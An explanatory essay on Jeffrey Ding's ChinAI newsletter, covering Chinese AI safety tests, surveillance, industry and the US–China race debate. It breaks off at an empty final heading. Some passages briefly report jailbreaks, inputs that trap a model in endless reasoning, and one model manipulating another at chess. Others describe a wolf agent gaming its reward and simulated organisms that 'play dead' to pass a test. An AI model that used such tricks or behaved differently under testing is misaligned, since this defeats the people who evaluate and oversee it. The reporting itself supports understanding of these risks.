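# ChinAI: Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI

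## What is ChinAI, and how is an issue made?

ChinAI is a free newsletter in which Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese-language writing about artificial intelligence into English and comments on it. Ding started it in early 2018 and sends it out roughly once a week; issue 372 appeared in August 2026. Most issues cover a single Chinese text, which Ding calls the feature translation. It might be a think tank's white paper, a trade-press article on a startup little known abroad, or a magazine story about delivery drivers. Ding summarises the text in the email and links to a fuller English version in a separate document.

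### An email to ten friends

Ding was studying for a master's degree at Oxford when a new research group there, the Centre for the Governance of AI, advertised for interns and listed Chinese among the preferred skills. He joined in 2017. That July, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030. The plan drew a great deal of attention abroad, which Ding thought excessive because Chinese companies and local governments were already pursuing AI. He told Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*, that the central government was in a sense following those companies and local governments.

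Ding's first job was to write a report on Chinese AI, which came out in March 2018 as *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. While researching it, he kept finding Chinese texts that few Western analysts had read. One was a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry that publishes white papers and tests AI models. Ding translated parts of the book and emailed them to ten or so friends. He recalled in McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding* that they liked the translations, so he kept sending one every week, and the email grew into a newsletter.

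Ding knew enough Chinese to translate. His family moved from Shanghai to Iowa City when he was three, his parents sent him to Chinese school for three hours every weekend, and he later majored in Chinese at the University of Iowa. In *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, from 2018, he introduced himself as an Oxford graduate student. He went on to write the newsletter during fellowships at Stanford and, by 2024, as an assistant professor at George Washington University. He has always written it alongside a dissertation or an academic job, and the footer of each issue describes the translations as "(sometimes) weekly", but he keeps close to a weekly schedule. The archive of Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter* lists eleven issues between 9 March and 26 May 2026, with one week missed.

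### Why translate at all?

Ding points to what he calls a language asymmetry, in which Chinese AI researchers read what people publish in English but few English speakers read what people publish in Chinese. Looking back on the newsletter's first year in April 2019, he said Chinese outlets had taken only a day or two to translate and analyse the *Malicious Use of AI* report, announcements of breakthroughs by DeepMind and OpenAI, and an op-ed on human-centred AI by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. He attributed the speed to fierce competition among Chinese science and technology media. According to TechNode's *China Tech Talk 76 US vs China AI asymmetries with Jeffrey Ding* (2019), Andrew Ng, a former chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, had pointed out the asymmetry years before.

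Ding gives examples without a count, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Michael Chui, who interviewed him for McKinsey Global Institute, remarked that the institute's English reports appear on the Chinese social network Weibo well before its official translations are ready. A CAICT report that Ding translated in issue 343 cites a German working paper on jailbreaking language models, an international list of software vulnerabilities and Stanford's AI Index. Ding thinks the gap has narrowed a little as more English-language outlets and research centres hire people who read Chinese, and he told Chui that there would be no use for him if it ever closed.

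The newsletter's second and bolder claim is that on many questions about Chinese AI "the people with the most knowledge and insight are Chinese people themselves", writing in Chinese. Ding describes this as a bet in the *ChinAI Newsletter* podcast, which carries narrated versions of the issues. He told Wiblin and Harris that a German who wants to follow Silicon Valley would read *MIT Technology Review*, Bloomberg and *The New York Times* rather than rely on *Der Spiegel*, which may have three people covering it. This is a good argument that Chinese sources offer more coverage, but a weaker one that they are candid, because the people who know most may be unable to print what they know. Ding partly concedes this in the same interview, crediting foreign correspondents in China with stories that "you can't get in some of China's censored media". He also thought some of the best work on the subject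 was still in English, and said about 60 per cent of his own reading was in Chinese.

### From the scan to the inbox

Ding estimated in *Inside China’s AI Strategy*, an April 2025 podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, that finding a text to translate is about half the work. He goes through public accounts on WeChat, the messaging app where much of the Chinese technology press publishes, and watches what friends post and what colleagues in China argue about in group chats.

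Ding returns to some outlets often. CAICT supplied two of the ten articles that he previewed in issue 326 of ChinAI. For industry news he reads trade portals such as Leiphone and jiqizhixin, for internet regulation an offshoot of the business magazine *Caijing*, and for long human-interest reporting the magazine *Renwu* ("People"). He has also come to like the reports of Chinese consulting firms. Another source is "self-media", the Chinese term for independent writers and small outlets that publish on platforms such as WeChat. Ding admits that he knows some of these sources better than others. In issue 365, he notes that he has followed one account since 2021 but has not "browsed them that closely".

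Once Ding has a text, he opens the issue with a "Context" note on where it comes from. In a typical note, in issue 184, he introduces an article on programmers who find themselves unwanted at 35. He names the outlet and its parent magazine, and mentions the magazine's reputation for critical, investigative work. Next, under "Key Takeaways", he summarizes the text and adds his own remarks. He then links to the full translation, a shared online document that readers can comment on. It begins with a notice that the translation is "informal and unofficial", a credit to the original author and a link to the Chinese text. The issue closes with "Four to Forward", usually four reading recommendations, which don't have to be about China or even AI. One recent set included a review of a film about nuclear war.

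Ding occasionally lets readers choose his next feature translation. In these issues, called Around the Horn after an American sports panel show, he previews ten Chinese articles from the past week or so, each with a few lines of summary and a line on the source. Readers vote by replying to the email or commenting on the post, and paying readers' votes count for more.

In issue 350, of 9 March 2026, for example, the ten articles included pieces on the craze for OpenClaw, an AI agent, on AI-made shop signs in a county town and on a resignation from Alibaba's Qwen model team, as well as a warning not to be fooled by the dancing robots of the Spring Festival television gala. Readers chose an announcement that CAICT was opening its first round of AI safety tests for 2026. As Ding explained a week later in issue 351, the announcement did little more than invite companies to register their models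 and give the months of the tests. He instead translated a CAICT research report from November 2025 that reviewed the institute's earlier tests, including some that had rated two Chinese coding models as high risk.

In effect, the readers had voted for a subject, and Ding picked the text. Before issue 343, he hoped they would choose an article called "The People who Resist AI", but they voted overwhelmingly for a CAICT slide deck.

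### Tips, contributors and slow news

Ding funds ChinAI through what he calls a Guardian/Wikipedia-style tipping model. Every subscriber gets the same newsletter, and those who can afford to pay do so that others don't have to. Paying subscribers get only small extras. Their votes count for more in Around the Horn, and in the early days they also got a library document that sorted the translations by subject.

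A good part of the money goes to outside contributors, whom Ding brought in because he could not keep turning out 10,000-word translations every week. He wrote in issue 73 of ChinAI (2019) that he had learned this from severe neck pain the year before. Contributors translate articles, help with difficult technical passages and sometimes report. Issue 73 includes an anonymous contributor's account of a conference held by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research body that the city's government had helped set up. Ding's own comments, printed underneath, were less respectful. The academy's dean had said that it had released the world's largest dataset for object detection. Ding looked up the paper, found that it came from the facial recognition company Megvii and acknowledged the academy among its funders, and wondered whether the academy's contribution was mostly public relations.

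Ding told the Future of Life Institute that the hard part for contributors, as for him, is finding an article worth translating.

Ding prefers what he calls "slow news" and unglamorous subjects. His fullest example is an article about a company in Chengdu that uses computer vision to spot defects on production lines, including lines that make knives. He told the McKinsey Global Institute that such a story will never make the front page of *The Wall Street Journal*, but he thinks it matters as much as facial recognition because the economic value of AI will depend on many dull improvements like this. He accepts that this choice keeps his readership down. In issue 184, written for the newsletter's fourth birthday, he worried that newsletters "dominated by a singular (often male) voice" can do harm if they grow too big, since his aim is a wider range of views on Chinese AI. Two years later,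 in issue 258, he compared his translations to the noodle soup at a hole-in-the-wall shop that locals love and influencers would ruin.

### How good is this as evidence?

The worry about a single voice is fair, and contributors and votes only partly address it. By issue 365, Ding had run 26 rounds of Around the Horn, so readers had voted on about one issue in fourteen, always from a list of ten that he had drawn up. Otherwise, English readers of ChinAI see the Chinese writing on AI that one well-informed academic found interesting that week. He says he likes variety, as on a restaurant menu that changes with the season, which makes the newsletter better but its selection less representative. Readers can learn from an issue that somebody in China holds a view or that a document exists, but not how common the view is.

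The people Ding translates also have their own interests. CAICT answers to the ministry that oversees the industry, works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part in its tests, and anonymises most of the results. Ding is aware of the general problem. When Wiblin and Harris asked him why everyone in technology seems to think they are falling behind, he answered that interest groups say so to win funding. Yet he also told the Future of Life Institute that Chinese sources admitting to low rates of digitisation had shaped his academic work, and among them he named Alibaba's research institute. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it has an obvious reason to find that Chinese firms have not digitised enough. The finding may still be right, but it isn't quite an admission against interest. The *China x AI Reference List* (2025), which Ding commented on in draft, advises caution with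 any source that claims "China does X", because even the party-state is a collection of bodies with different aims. The Context notes help here because they at least identify which body produced the text.

Long documents also cause problems. Ding says in issue 351 that he had read only half of the 40-page report, and in issue 343 that he had translated only the first half of the slides. When he leaves passages out of a linked translation, he marks the gap, as he did for four paragraphs on Chinese as a "poetic" language in Anne's *In the AI era, is translation already dead?* (2024). Partial reading has led to at least one mistake. In issue 315, he concluded that CAICT's safety tests had shrunk over time to little more than checks for hallucination, meaning made-up facts in a model's answers, and he repeated this in issue 343. To his credit, he reported in issue 351, after seeing another CAICT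 document, that he had missed a whole set of tests on coding models.

Even a complete translation involves choices, and the most important one for this subject is how to translate *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists increasingly distinguish the two. Ding told the Future of Life Institute that safety is about preventing accidents, and security is about preventing misuse or unauthorised use. A translator therefore has to choose one word or print both. In issue 351 Ding mostly prints both, even when the result is as clumsy as "AI smartphone safety/security capabilities".

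If Ding had chosen one English word for *anquan*, either choice could have misled readers. An "AI Safety Research Report" from an institute under a Chinese ministry would have suggested to many that Chinese officials share the concerns of Western researchers who fear losing control of powerful systems. An "AI Security Research Report" would have suggested a report about hacking. The CAICT report covers attacks and unreliable models, but it also treats a model's handling of sensitive content as a matter of *anquan*, which readers wouldn't expect from either English title. The slash is therefore probably the most faithful translation, although readers must work out, phrase by phrase, which sense the Chinese author meant.

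Ding himself does not always keep to it. The headline of issue 351 uses "AI Safety Evaluations", while the text below refers to a "content security risk". Another newsletter, AI Safety in China, calls CAICT's tests of coding models a "safety evaluation" in one line and "security assessments" in the next. Counting translated documents with "safety" in the title would therefore measure translators' habits as well as Chinese interest in AI safety.

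The term "value alignment" (价值对齐) is similarly misleading. In English it usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend, but Ding says that in Chinese it sometimes means keeping a chatbot's answers politically acceptable. He usually handles such terms by putting the Chinese in square brackets after the English, which lets readers who know some Chinese check his translation but does little for other readers.

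Ding openly relies on machine translation for his first drafts. When Wiblin and Harris asked whether he was fluent in Mandarin, he said he was fluent in the sense that he could put text into Google Translate and correct it. In 2025 he told the Future of Life Institute that he still ran every text through Google Translate first, and called machine translation one of the biggest improvements to his work. The danger of this method is that a mistranslation can read smoothly and go unnoticed. Anne, a professional translator whose essay Ding translated in issue 258, gives the example of an English abstract that reported "limited evidence" that bilingual children learn to speak later. The phrase meant that the evidence was too thin to support the conclusion, but Google Translate and ChatGPT both translated it into Chinese as saying that there was some evidence, though not much. ChatGPT explained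 the phrase correctly when she asked in English, but repeated the mistake when she asked it to translate the sentence again. Her essay dates from March 2024, and newer systems may well get this right.

Many of Ding's notes concern whether the Chinese text is true, so better translation software would not make them redundant. In issue 343, the CAICT authors describe DeepSeek beating ChatGPT at Chinese chess after persuading it that the rules had changed. Ding thinks they meant ordinary chess and points to a YouTube video of the match. They also warn that a criminal chatbot named KawaiiGPT can be set up in under five minutes, and Ding cites a separate analysis that found such tools technically underwhelming. An accurate translation alone would have reproduced both the probable slip about chess and the unqualified warning.

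## What do the translations show about AI safety, ethics and government policy in China?

Several early issues of ChinAI contradicted the common Western claim that Chinese people do not care about privacy or the ethics of AI. In his April 2019 review of the newsletter's first year, Ding called the claim about privacy "absolutely dehumanizing", though he accepted that Chinese notions of privacy might differ from Western ones. He cited the Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Center, which had assessed the transparency of privacy policies on 1,550 websites and apps. He also cited Tencent's request that the industry ministry intervene in a dispute with Huawei over whether Huawei's Honor Magic phone infringed users' privacy.

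Tencent was fighting a rival over valuable data, so that example mainly shows that a company could expect a regulator to take a privacy complaint seriously. Ordinary users' reactions are better evidence. When Chinese schools began testing cameras that monitor pupils' attention, Weibo users compared one of the systems to George Orwell's *1984*, and a hashtag users posted to thank God they had already graduated drew more than 23 million views, according to Caixin Global's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom* (2019). People who post about the cameras are mostly those bothered by them, so these reactions don't show how widespread the worry is. But they are enough to refute the sweeping claim that "Chinese people don't care".

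More than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents think AI does more good than harm, compared with less than 45 per cent of Americans, according to figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites. Somebody can hold that view and still object to a camera in the classroom, so such objections don't mean that the Chinese public is hostile to AI.

### Two early warnings about advanced AI

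Ding devoted all of ChinAI issue 14, in 2018, to a long essay by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. He titled the issue *The Bostrom of China*, after Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Zhao lists four near-term worries, beginning with a paradox about self-driving cars. The long-term danger he describes is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a later book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhao describes such a system as self-conscious as well as superior in ability. He treats its arrival as a political problem as much as a metaphysical one, because humans would lose their central place in their own world.

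Zhou Zhihua, who leads an AI laboratory at Nanjing University, discussed strong AI, roughly AI with a mind equal to a human's, in an article for the China Computer Federation, the country's professional society for computer scientists. According to Ding's summary, Zhou argued that AI researchers should stay away from strong AI even if it is possible.

Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay, and his evidence for Zhao's standing comes from a professor of political philosophy who told him that Zhao was "very influential and insightful". But according to Noema's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, many Chinese philosophers share Zhao's worry that automation and the manipulation of data will erode human autonomy, and almost none of their discussion has reached the Western media.

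Zhou wrote for his own profession's magazine, which makes him harder to dismiss as an outsider, but not all his colleagues agreed. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* recounts that a month later the magazine printed "Different Views on Artificial General Intelligence" by Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University who had been writing about advanced AI since 2015. The question was still open five years later, when the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023) surveyed 1,032 people, mainly students and scholars of AI. Zhao and Zhou show that prominent Chinese thinkers were discussing the dangers of advanced AI in 2018, but not that most Chinese researchers wanted to stop developing it.

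Huang was also the dean who presented the Beijing Academy of AI's first year of work at its 2019 conference. The anonymous account in ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019) is mostly about money, talent and dependence on America. About 1,500 people attended, and a vice-minister of science and a vice-mayor of Beijing gave speeches. The academy planned to choose 300 scholars over three years and pay each about $71,000 a year, or about $21 million a year once all are in place. Huang complained that even the youngest scholar so far was not young enough, because Turing and Gödel had done their groundbreaking work at 24.

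Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, told the conference that Nvidia held nearly 70 per cent of the world market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. His laboratory had built a code-sharing site, largely in case the United States cut off access to GitHub, the American equivalent used worldwide. The contributor doubted that the laboratory's site would succeed, because researchers want to use the same tools as their collaborators, but was more impressed by the "immense efforts" of local governments to carry out the national AI plan.

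The programme also covered ethics and governance. Ding was scathing about the academy's technical research but made an exception for its work on ethics and safety. Later events support his judgement. In March 2024 the academy helped host a meeting in Beijing at which 24 experts, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, signed a statement on "red lines" for AI. According to AI Safety in China, the five red lines included AI systems seeking power, practising deception, and copying or improving themselves without human control. Western researchers who fear losing control of AI share these concerns.

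### The wolf that ran into a rock

Safety also reached a much larger Chinese audience, by way of a joke. In 2021 Ding translated an article from the technology outlet xinzhiyuan about a simple game in which a learning algorithm steered a wolf that was meant to hunt sheep. After many rounds of training, the wolf ran into a rock and died. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* gives the scoring rule:

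- catching a sheep: +10 points
- hitting a rock: −1 point
- each second without a catch: −0.1 points

The wolf killed itself because the algorithm had learned, over 20,000 training iterations, that hitting a rock lost fewer points than a failed chase. Suppose a chase lasts 20 seconds. A wolf that catches nothing loses 2 points, while a wolf that hits a rock after two seconds loses only 1.2. Chasing gives a better average score only if the wolf catches a sheep in more than 8 per cent of its attempts, and an untrained wolf may do worse than that.

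Ding calls the wolf a "misspecified" AI system, meaning its designers rewarded the wrong thing. Some Chinese commenters also blamed the scoring rule. But the rule rewarded the right thing, since a wolf that catches its sheep in 20 seconds scores 8 points, far more than any dead wolf can. One of the designers, who goes by Sdust, said in a video that the main problem was too little training, and the wolf did learn to hunt after more iterations. It had settled on a poor strategy before finding the good one. This is a real problem in machine learning, but it is less alarming than a system that gets the highest score by doing what nobody wanted.

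Most readers took the wolf to be about themselves. Weibo users saw their own burnout in it, and one wrote that it explained "why so many young people are no longer willing to work hard anymore". Another compared the wolves to temporary workers who lost a bit of their youth every second, the sheep to the promotions and bonuses they would never get, and the rock to *tangping* ("lying flat"), the fashionable word for refusing to take part in an overly competitive society.

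The translations also include technical discussion, such as a thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, that collected 28 cases of AI systems behaving in ways their designers had not expected. In one case, the computer scientist Charles Ofria bred simulated organisms and deleted any mutant that reproduced too fast in a test environment. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and "play dead" until it was over. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they still evolved to pass it some of the time.

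Ding was delighted, because people had often asked him whether anyone in China talked about technical AI safety and he could now answer, "Yes, and moreover, it's gone viral." He later named the issue one of his four favourites of the year. He was right that some Chinese people were discussing the subject in public, but his evidence doesn't show that the safety discussion went viral. The Weibo posts he quotes are about work, and the safety discussion he cites took place in a thread on a different site.

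### CAICT and its safety tests

Since 2024 the newsletter's best evidence on AI safety has come from CAICT, an institute of the industry ministry. Its tests show which dangers the institute thinks are worth measuring and how Chinese models perform. CAICT can test, grade and certify models, but it does not make law. Binding rules come from elsewhere, such as the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in 2023. Ding recommends an interview in which the law professor Zhang Linghan explains that Chinese rules do not require developers of the most advanced models to regularly attack their own systems to find weaknesses. The rules rely mainly on researchers' ethics and on prompt reports to the government.

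In June 2025, Ding checked on three Chinese safety benchmarks for ChinAI's *Abandoned?* and found that only CAICT's was still being updated, with new results every quarter. The group behind SuperCLUE-Safety had last updated its benchmark in January 2024, and the Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University had last updated theirs in December 2023. CAICT's first round, in April 2024, included questions on a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", which are close to Western researchers' worries about AI that turns against people.

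The fullest results are in the report Ding translated for ChinAI issue 351, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). In July 2025 CAICT published an assessment of how safe and secure 15 models were as coding tools. Nine were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model "controllable risk", its mildest category, three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. Strikingly, it published these results about three of the country's best-known developers. But the grades depend on thresholds that CAICT chose, and nine of the models came from one company, so the results are a poor guide to the Chinese industry as a whole.

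The same report describes other tests:

- With Ant Group, the financial technology company, CAICT examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes out before it answers. It found "sensitive categories" in 6 per cent of cases and called this a new type of content risk.
- When testers tried to coax harmful content out of an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, its rate of harmful output rose by 200 per cent. In other words the rate tripled, which could mean from 1 per cent to 3 or from 20 to 60.
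- Researchers at Peking University found that a short phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree could send R1 into a chain of reasoning that never ended. Random garbled characters could do the same.

*The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), treats AI safety in China as a form of political control. CAICT's test that searches a model's reasoning for sensitive content fits that description, but its work on runaway reasoning and risky coding tools does not, so censorship is only part of what CAICT does.

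CAICT widened the programme to five areas for 2026. Besides coding models, companies could submit platforms for developing models, the AI functions of smartphones and AI agents that automate security testing. Ding was most interested in a test of how much coding an AI system does on its own. CAICT scheduled the tests for June and July and planned to issue certificates and publish the results afterwards.

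CAICT continued its quarterly benchmark in 2026. Ding listed the first-quarter results among the ten articles in issue 358, in May, and the second-quarter results, for AI agents, in *Around the Horn (26th episode)*. By his summary, CAICT found that the agents mostly kept their content under control, apart from some made-up facts, but "exhibited high rates of harmful behavior in other areas". This result is concerning because agents act on a user's behalf, and harmful actions are harder to filter out than forbidden sentences.

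### The state as a customer

The Chinese state also buys AI, much of it for surveillance. Ding's 2019 review cites the consulting firm Yiou's list of China's top 100 AI companies, on which security companies were the largest group.

One of the newsletter's first issues was about Xinjiang, the north-western region where the government has put Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities under mass surveillance. In *Companies involved in expanding China's public security apparatus in Xinjiang*, Ding translated Chinese articles about a security trade fair in the regional capital, Urumqi, in August 2017. The regional police held a forum there on AI and video data. Megvii, a facial recognition startup then valued at $1 billion, had become an official technical support unit of the police's video laboratory in Xinjiang. Bitmain, better known for its bitcoin-mining chips, hoped to contribute to the region's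 "long-term peace and stability", the government's phrase for its security campaign.

These texts are strong evidence that the companies wanted the business, since they were advertising for it, but weak evidence of what the cameras could do. Ding wrote in the issue that it was hard to tell what happens at such fairs. A year later he warned that facial recognition, the price of cameras and a shortage of computing power all limited how well the police could track people in real time.

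Ding returns to old subjects, which helps because a company's sales pitch can go out of date. In May 2018 he wrote about MiningLamp, a startup that sold data analysis to police departments and was known as "China's Palantir", after the American company that began with military, intelligence and police customers. He returned to it in *A 10,000-character treatise on China's Palantir?* (2026), which featured a long article from Leiphone. MiningLamp and its rivals were still trying to catch up with Palantir, and Ding judged the gap to be "still very very wide".

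The article blames customers more than algorithms for the gap between Chinese firms and Palantir. Palantir sends engineers to work inside a client's organisation and then builds what they learn into its products. Chinese clients won't pay for that much consulting, and MiningLamp's staff begin a job by working out how the client's old systems were put together. Menglin Li, a vice-president at MiningLamp, said that Palantir lets its employees serve as commissioned officers in the American military, which is "almost unimaginable in China". Ding takes this as evidence against the common assumption that China's policy of military-civil fusion gives its army easy access to private technology companies. Li has a motive to blame the market for his company's position, but a firm in his business would rather not have the weakness he describes, and officials seem to think the gap is worth studying.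 On 15 May 2026 the head of China's National Data Administration and all four of his deputies attended a lecture on learning from Palantir, according to Trivium China's *NDA studies Palantir for China's data playbook* (2026).

In issue 357, of 4 May 2026, Ding translated an article about cameras in university classrooms, "Under the Camera's Gaze, I Changed from a University Lecturer into a 'Performer'", from the Chinese outlet Perpetual Light Studio. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, reports in its *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #10* (2026) that the cameras track whether students are paying attention, and that the system also analyses the lecturer's gestures and speech and checks lectures for "sensitive keywords". The lecturer, given the pseudonym Xiaoxi, teaches ideological and political education, which the Communist Party requires. Xiaoxi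 had wanted a brilliant classroom but now aimed for "the avoidance of errors and compliance".

Official texts describe the same technology very differently. A month before, the Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) had called for "intelligent technologies" to analyse classroom teaching behaviour, "so as to help teachers improve teaching quality". *Sun Yat-sen University's AI-powered Classroom Teaching Evaluation Reform System*, a favourable account from Peking University, presents image recognition and speech analysis as a way to give teachers immediate feedback. The ministry's plan does not mention sensitive keywords, so people who read only the plan would not have known to ask about them. Xiaoxi is one lecturer, though, and one article cannot show how many universities search lectures for such keywords.

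### What officials read and what they decide

Censorship in China removes some subjects far more thoroughly than others. A lecturer's complaint about surveillance appeared in print there, but the articles on Xinjiang come from the companies and the trade fair, and no one in them speaks for the people under surveillance. When a government suppresses dissent, people also stop writing it down, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that this leaves even the censors' AI systems with too few examples to learn from. It also limits what Ding can learn from translating. He can see what Chinese writers chose to publish, but he can't tell from their silence whether they agree with a policy or are afraid to criticise it.

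Official documents are a better guide to policy, although some are much closer to a decision than others. A ministry's action plan is an instruction to local governments and schools, while a CAICT report is advice. Sometimes the leaders are at least known to have heard the advice. In 2018 Tan Tieniu, a professor of computer vision, lectured on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, though its members were not obliged to follow what he said. ChinAI published part of the lecture in English before the full translation came out as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018).

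Leaders' speeches have a different weakness, which is that they are written for an audience. AI Safety in China reported that at Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to a car's brakes, without which no driver can accelerate with confidence. The comparison is a good argument for spending money on safety, but it is also a reassuring message for foreign investors.

The best test of whether advice matters is whether it ends up in a binding rule. Zhang Linghan's interview describes how experts shaped amendments to the measures on generative AI. Outsiders can check some of this account because the government published a draft for comment in April 2023 and the final text that July. They have no draft to compare for decisions that the government never puts out for comment, such as how the Xinjiang police use their video.

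## What do they show about Chinese AI companies, and do they undercut the idea of a US–China race?

Many American politicians, bankers and AI executives think the United States and China are in a race for AI leadership that one of them will win decisively. Their reasoning is serious. Very capable AI could give the first country to have it a lasting military and economic advantage, and few other countries have the money, engineers and computing power ("compute") to build the best systems. JPMorganChase, in *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), described "a two-country race" in which the United States leads in frontier (the most capable) models and China has deep engineering talent and cheap models.

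Ding has disputed the idea of a US–China AI race since 2018. He argues that outsiders overrate Chinese AI and that the two countries' industries are too entangled to compete as national teams. His main argument, which he later developed in a book, is that a country gains more power from using a technology widely than from inventing it.

### Half of America's score

In his 2018 report, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding listed the belief that China was winning an AI arms race as one of four myths. To test it, he estimated each country's share of the world total for four things that AI development needs, then averaged the four shares with equal weight to form an index.

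| Need | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of FPGAs, a type of reprogrammable chip | 5.8% | 46.2% |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| Companies | Number of AI companies; investment in them; startup funding | 25.9% | 41.1% |
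| Average | | 17 | 33 |

Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of Baidu, thought China's lead in data would outweigh everything else. Ding answered that data would have to matter over four times as much as each of the other factors for the two countries to be equal. His own figures put the threshold higher, at about 5.2 times. If data counts *w* times as much as each other factor, the two countries' totals are equal when 20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6.

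Ding called the index a first cut, and its data score is the least reliable part because a phone user is only a potential source of data. An essay he translated in the newsletter's first year illustrates the problem. Li Guofei, a well-known writer on Chinese investment, had interviewed insiders at Tencent, which owns WeChat and so should have known its users extremely well. As Ding recounted, Li found that departments treated customer data as their "private property". The team that ran WeChat's advertising algorithms was in a different department from WeChat and could not access its data. Li also thought Tencent had "pitifully few" engineers working only on better algorithms.

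Another essay, "Only Baidu and Huawei are Really Doing AI", came from the technology site Huxiu. Its author complained that few Chinese companies were producing the chips and basic software on which AI depends. That was a useful correction when headlines described China's technology giants as outspending Silicon Valley, but it is now out of date. Alibaba now makes one of the world's best-known families of models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the strongest Chinese labs, did not exist in 2018.

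The complaint about Tencent lasted longer. In 2025, ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants* featured an article whose author calculated that Tencent spent 168.1 billion yuan on share buybacks, dividends and debt repayment in 2024, more than twice its capital spending. The author called American export restrictions "only a small factor" and blamed the tech giants' own cynicism about technology. The article's title refers to "this US-China AI race", so the idea of a race is not only American.

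But none of this refutes the race narrative, because a country that is behind can still be racing. Ding needs his other two arguments to refute it.

### An American laboratory in Beijing

Ding's favourite example of entanglement is Microsoft Research Asia, which opened in Beijing in 1998 and became Microsoft's largest research centre outside its headquarters. By its twentieth anniversary it had trained more than 4,800 Chinese interns, over 500 of whom were working at large Chinese technology companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Microsoft also gained researchers such as Zhou Ming, who had taught at Tsinghua University for eight years, joined the centre as one of its first researchers and was still there two decades later. Given this history, Ding asks what it means to call a technology company American or Chinese.

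American and Chinese investors also funded AI startups in each other's countries. According to Ding's 2018 report, there were 20 American-backed investments in Chinese AI startups in 2017, up from five the year before, and 31 Chinese-backed investments in American ones, up from 19.

Someone who believes in the race could read the same history as a warning, since an American company trained many people who later worked for its rivals. Governments have also reduced the ties between the two countries' industries since then. Chinese participants at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai named export controls and American blacklists as their main complaint, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

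AI software still moves between the two countries in both directions. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (May 2026) notes that the American AI company Perplexity lets subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and earlier offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove the censorship. *The Country Cramming for the AI Revolution* (2026) describes ten young professionals who met in a living room near Hangzhou to learn to build websites with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Their first lesson was how to get around OpenAI's block on users in China.

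### The diffusion deficit

Ding's academic work is about general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, find uses in almost every industry and bring their full benefits only when those industries change how they work. Electricity is the standard example, and he puts AI in the same group. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy, is what matters for this group. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding argues that the United States pulled ahead of Britain and Germany between 1870 and 1914 because it spread machine tools across nearly all its industries, and that this mattered more than dominance in the new electrical and chemical industries.

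His thesis is that China has a diffusion deficit, which means that it is weaker at spreading new technologies through its economy than at producing them. He offers several measures:

- An International Telecommunication Union index of access to information technology, and its use, ranked China 83rd in the world, 67 places below the United States.
- American firms' average rate of cloud adoption in 2018 was over 85 per cent, more than double the Chinese rate. Companies reach most AI services through the cloud.
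- Fewer than one in ten small and medium-sized Chinese firms had begun using data-based predictions to improve their business, according to a 2020 report.
- China had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and its human resources ministry estimated a shortage of five million.
- Between 2015 and 2019, American academics and companies published more than twice as many joint AI papers as Chinese ones did.

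Ding blames government policy for part of the gap. Censorship and rules on where companies may store data make foreign cloud services hard for small businesses to use, and large state-owned firms hesitate to hand their data to an outside provider. Di Guo and Chenggang Xu reach a similar conclusion in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (2026), but they point to weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices.

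The deficit was real when Ding measured it, but most of his figures predate ChatGPT, and several concern older technologies. He still relied on the cloud comparison in May 2026. He also accepts that China spread mobile payments and high-speed rail very successfully. This is a significant concession because a chatbot on a phone is much more like a payment app than factory software, so China may spread some kinds of AI quickly and others slowly.

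The German research institute MERICS found in 2025 that local adoption of large language models was high, with hardware the main obstacle to wider use. The group near Hangzhou is part of the same trend. Such gatherings have become common in Chinese cities and towns over the past three years among young people, who face 18.9 per cent unemployment and often work as "one-person companies". Ding underrates this kind of adoption, but it is weak evidence about AI use in hospitals and factories. A recent survey that counted regular business use the same way in China and the US would be more useful than either side's examples.

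### What happened to the DeepSeek boxes?

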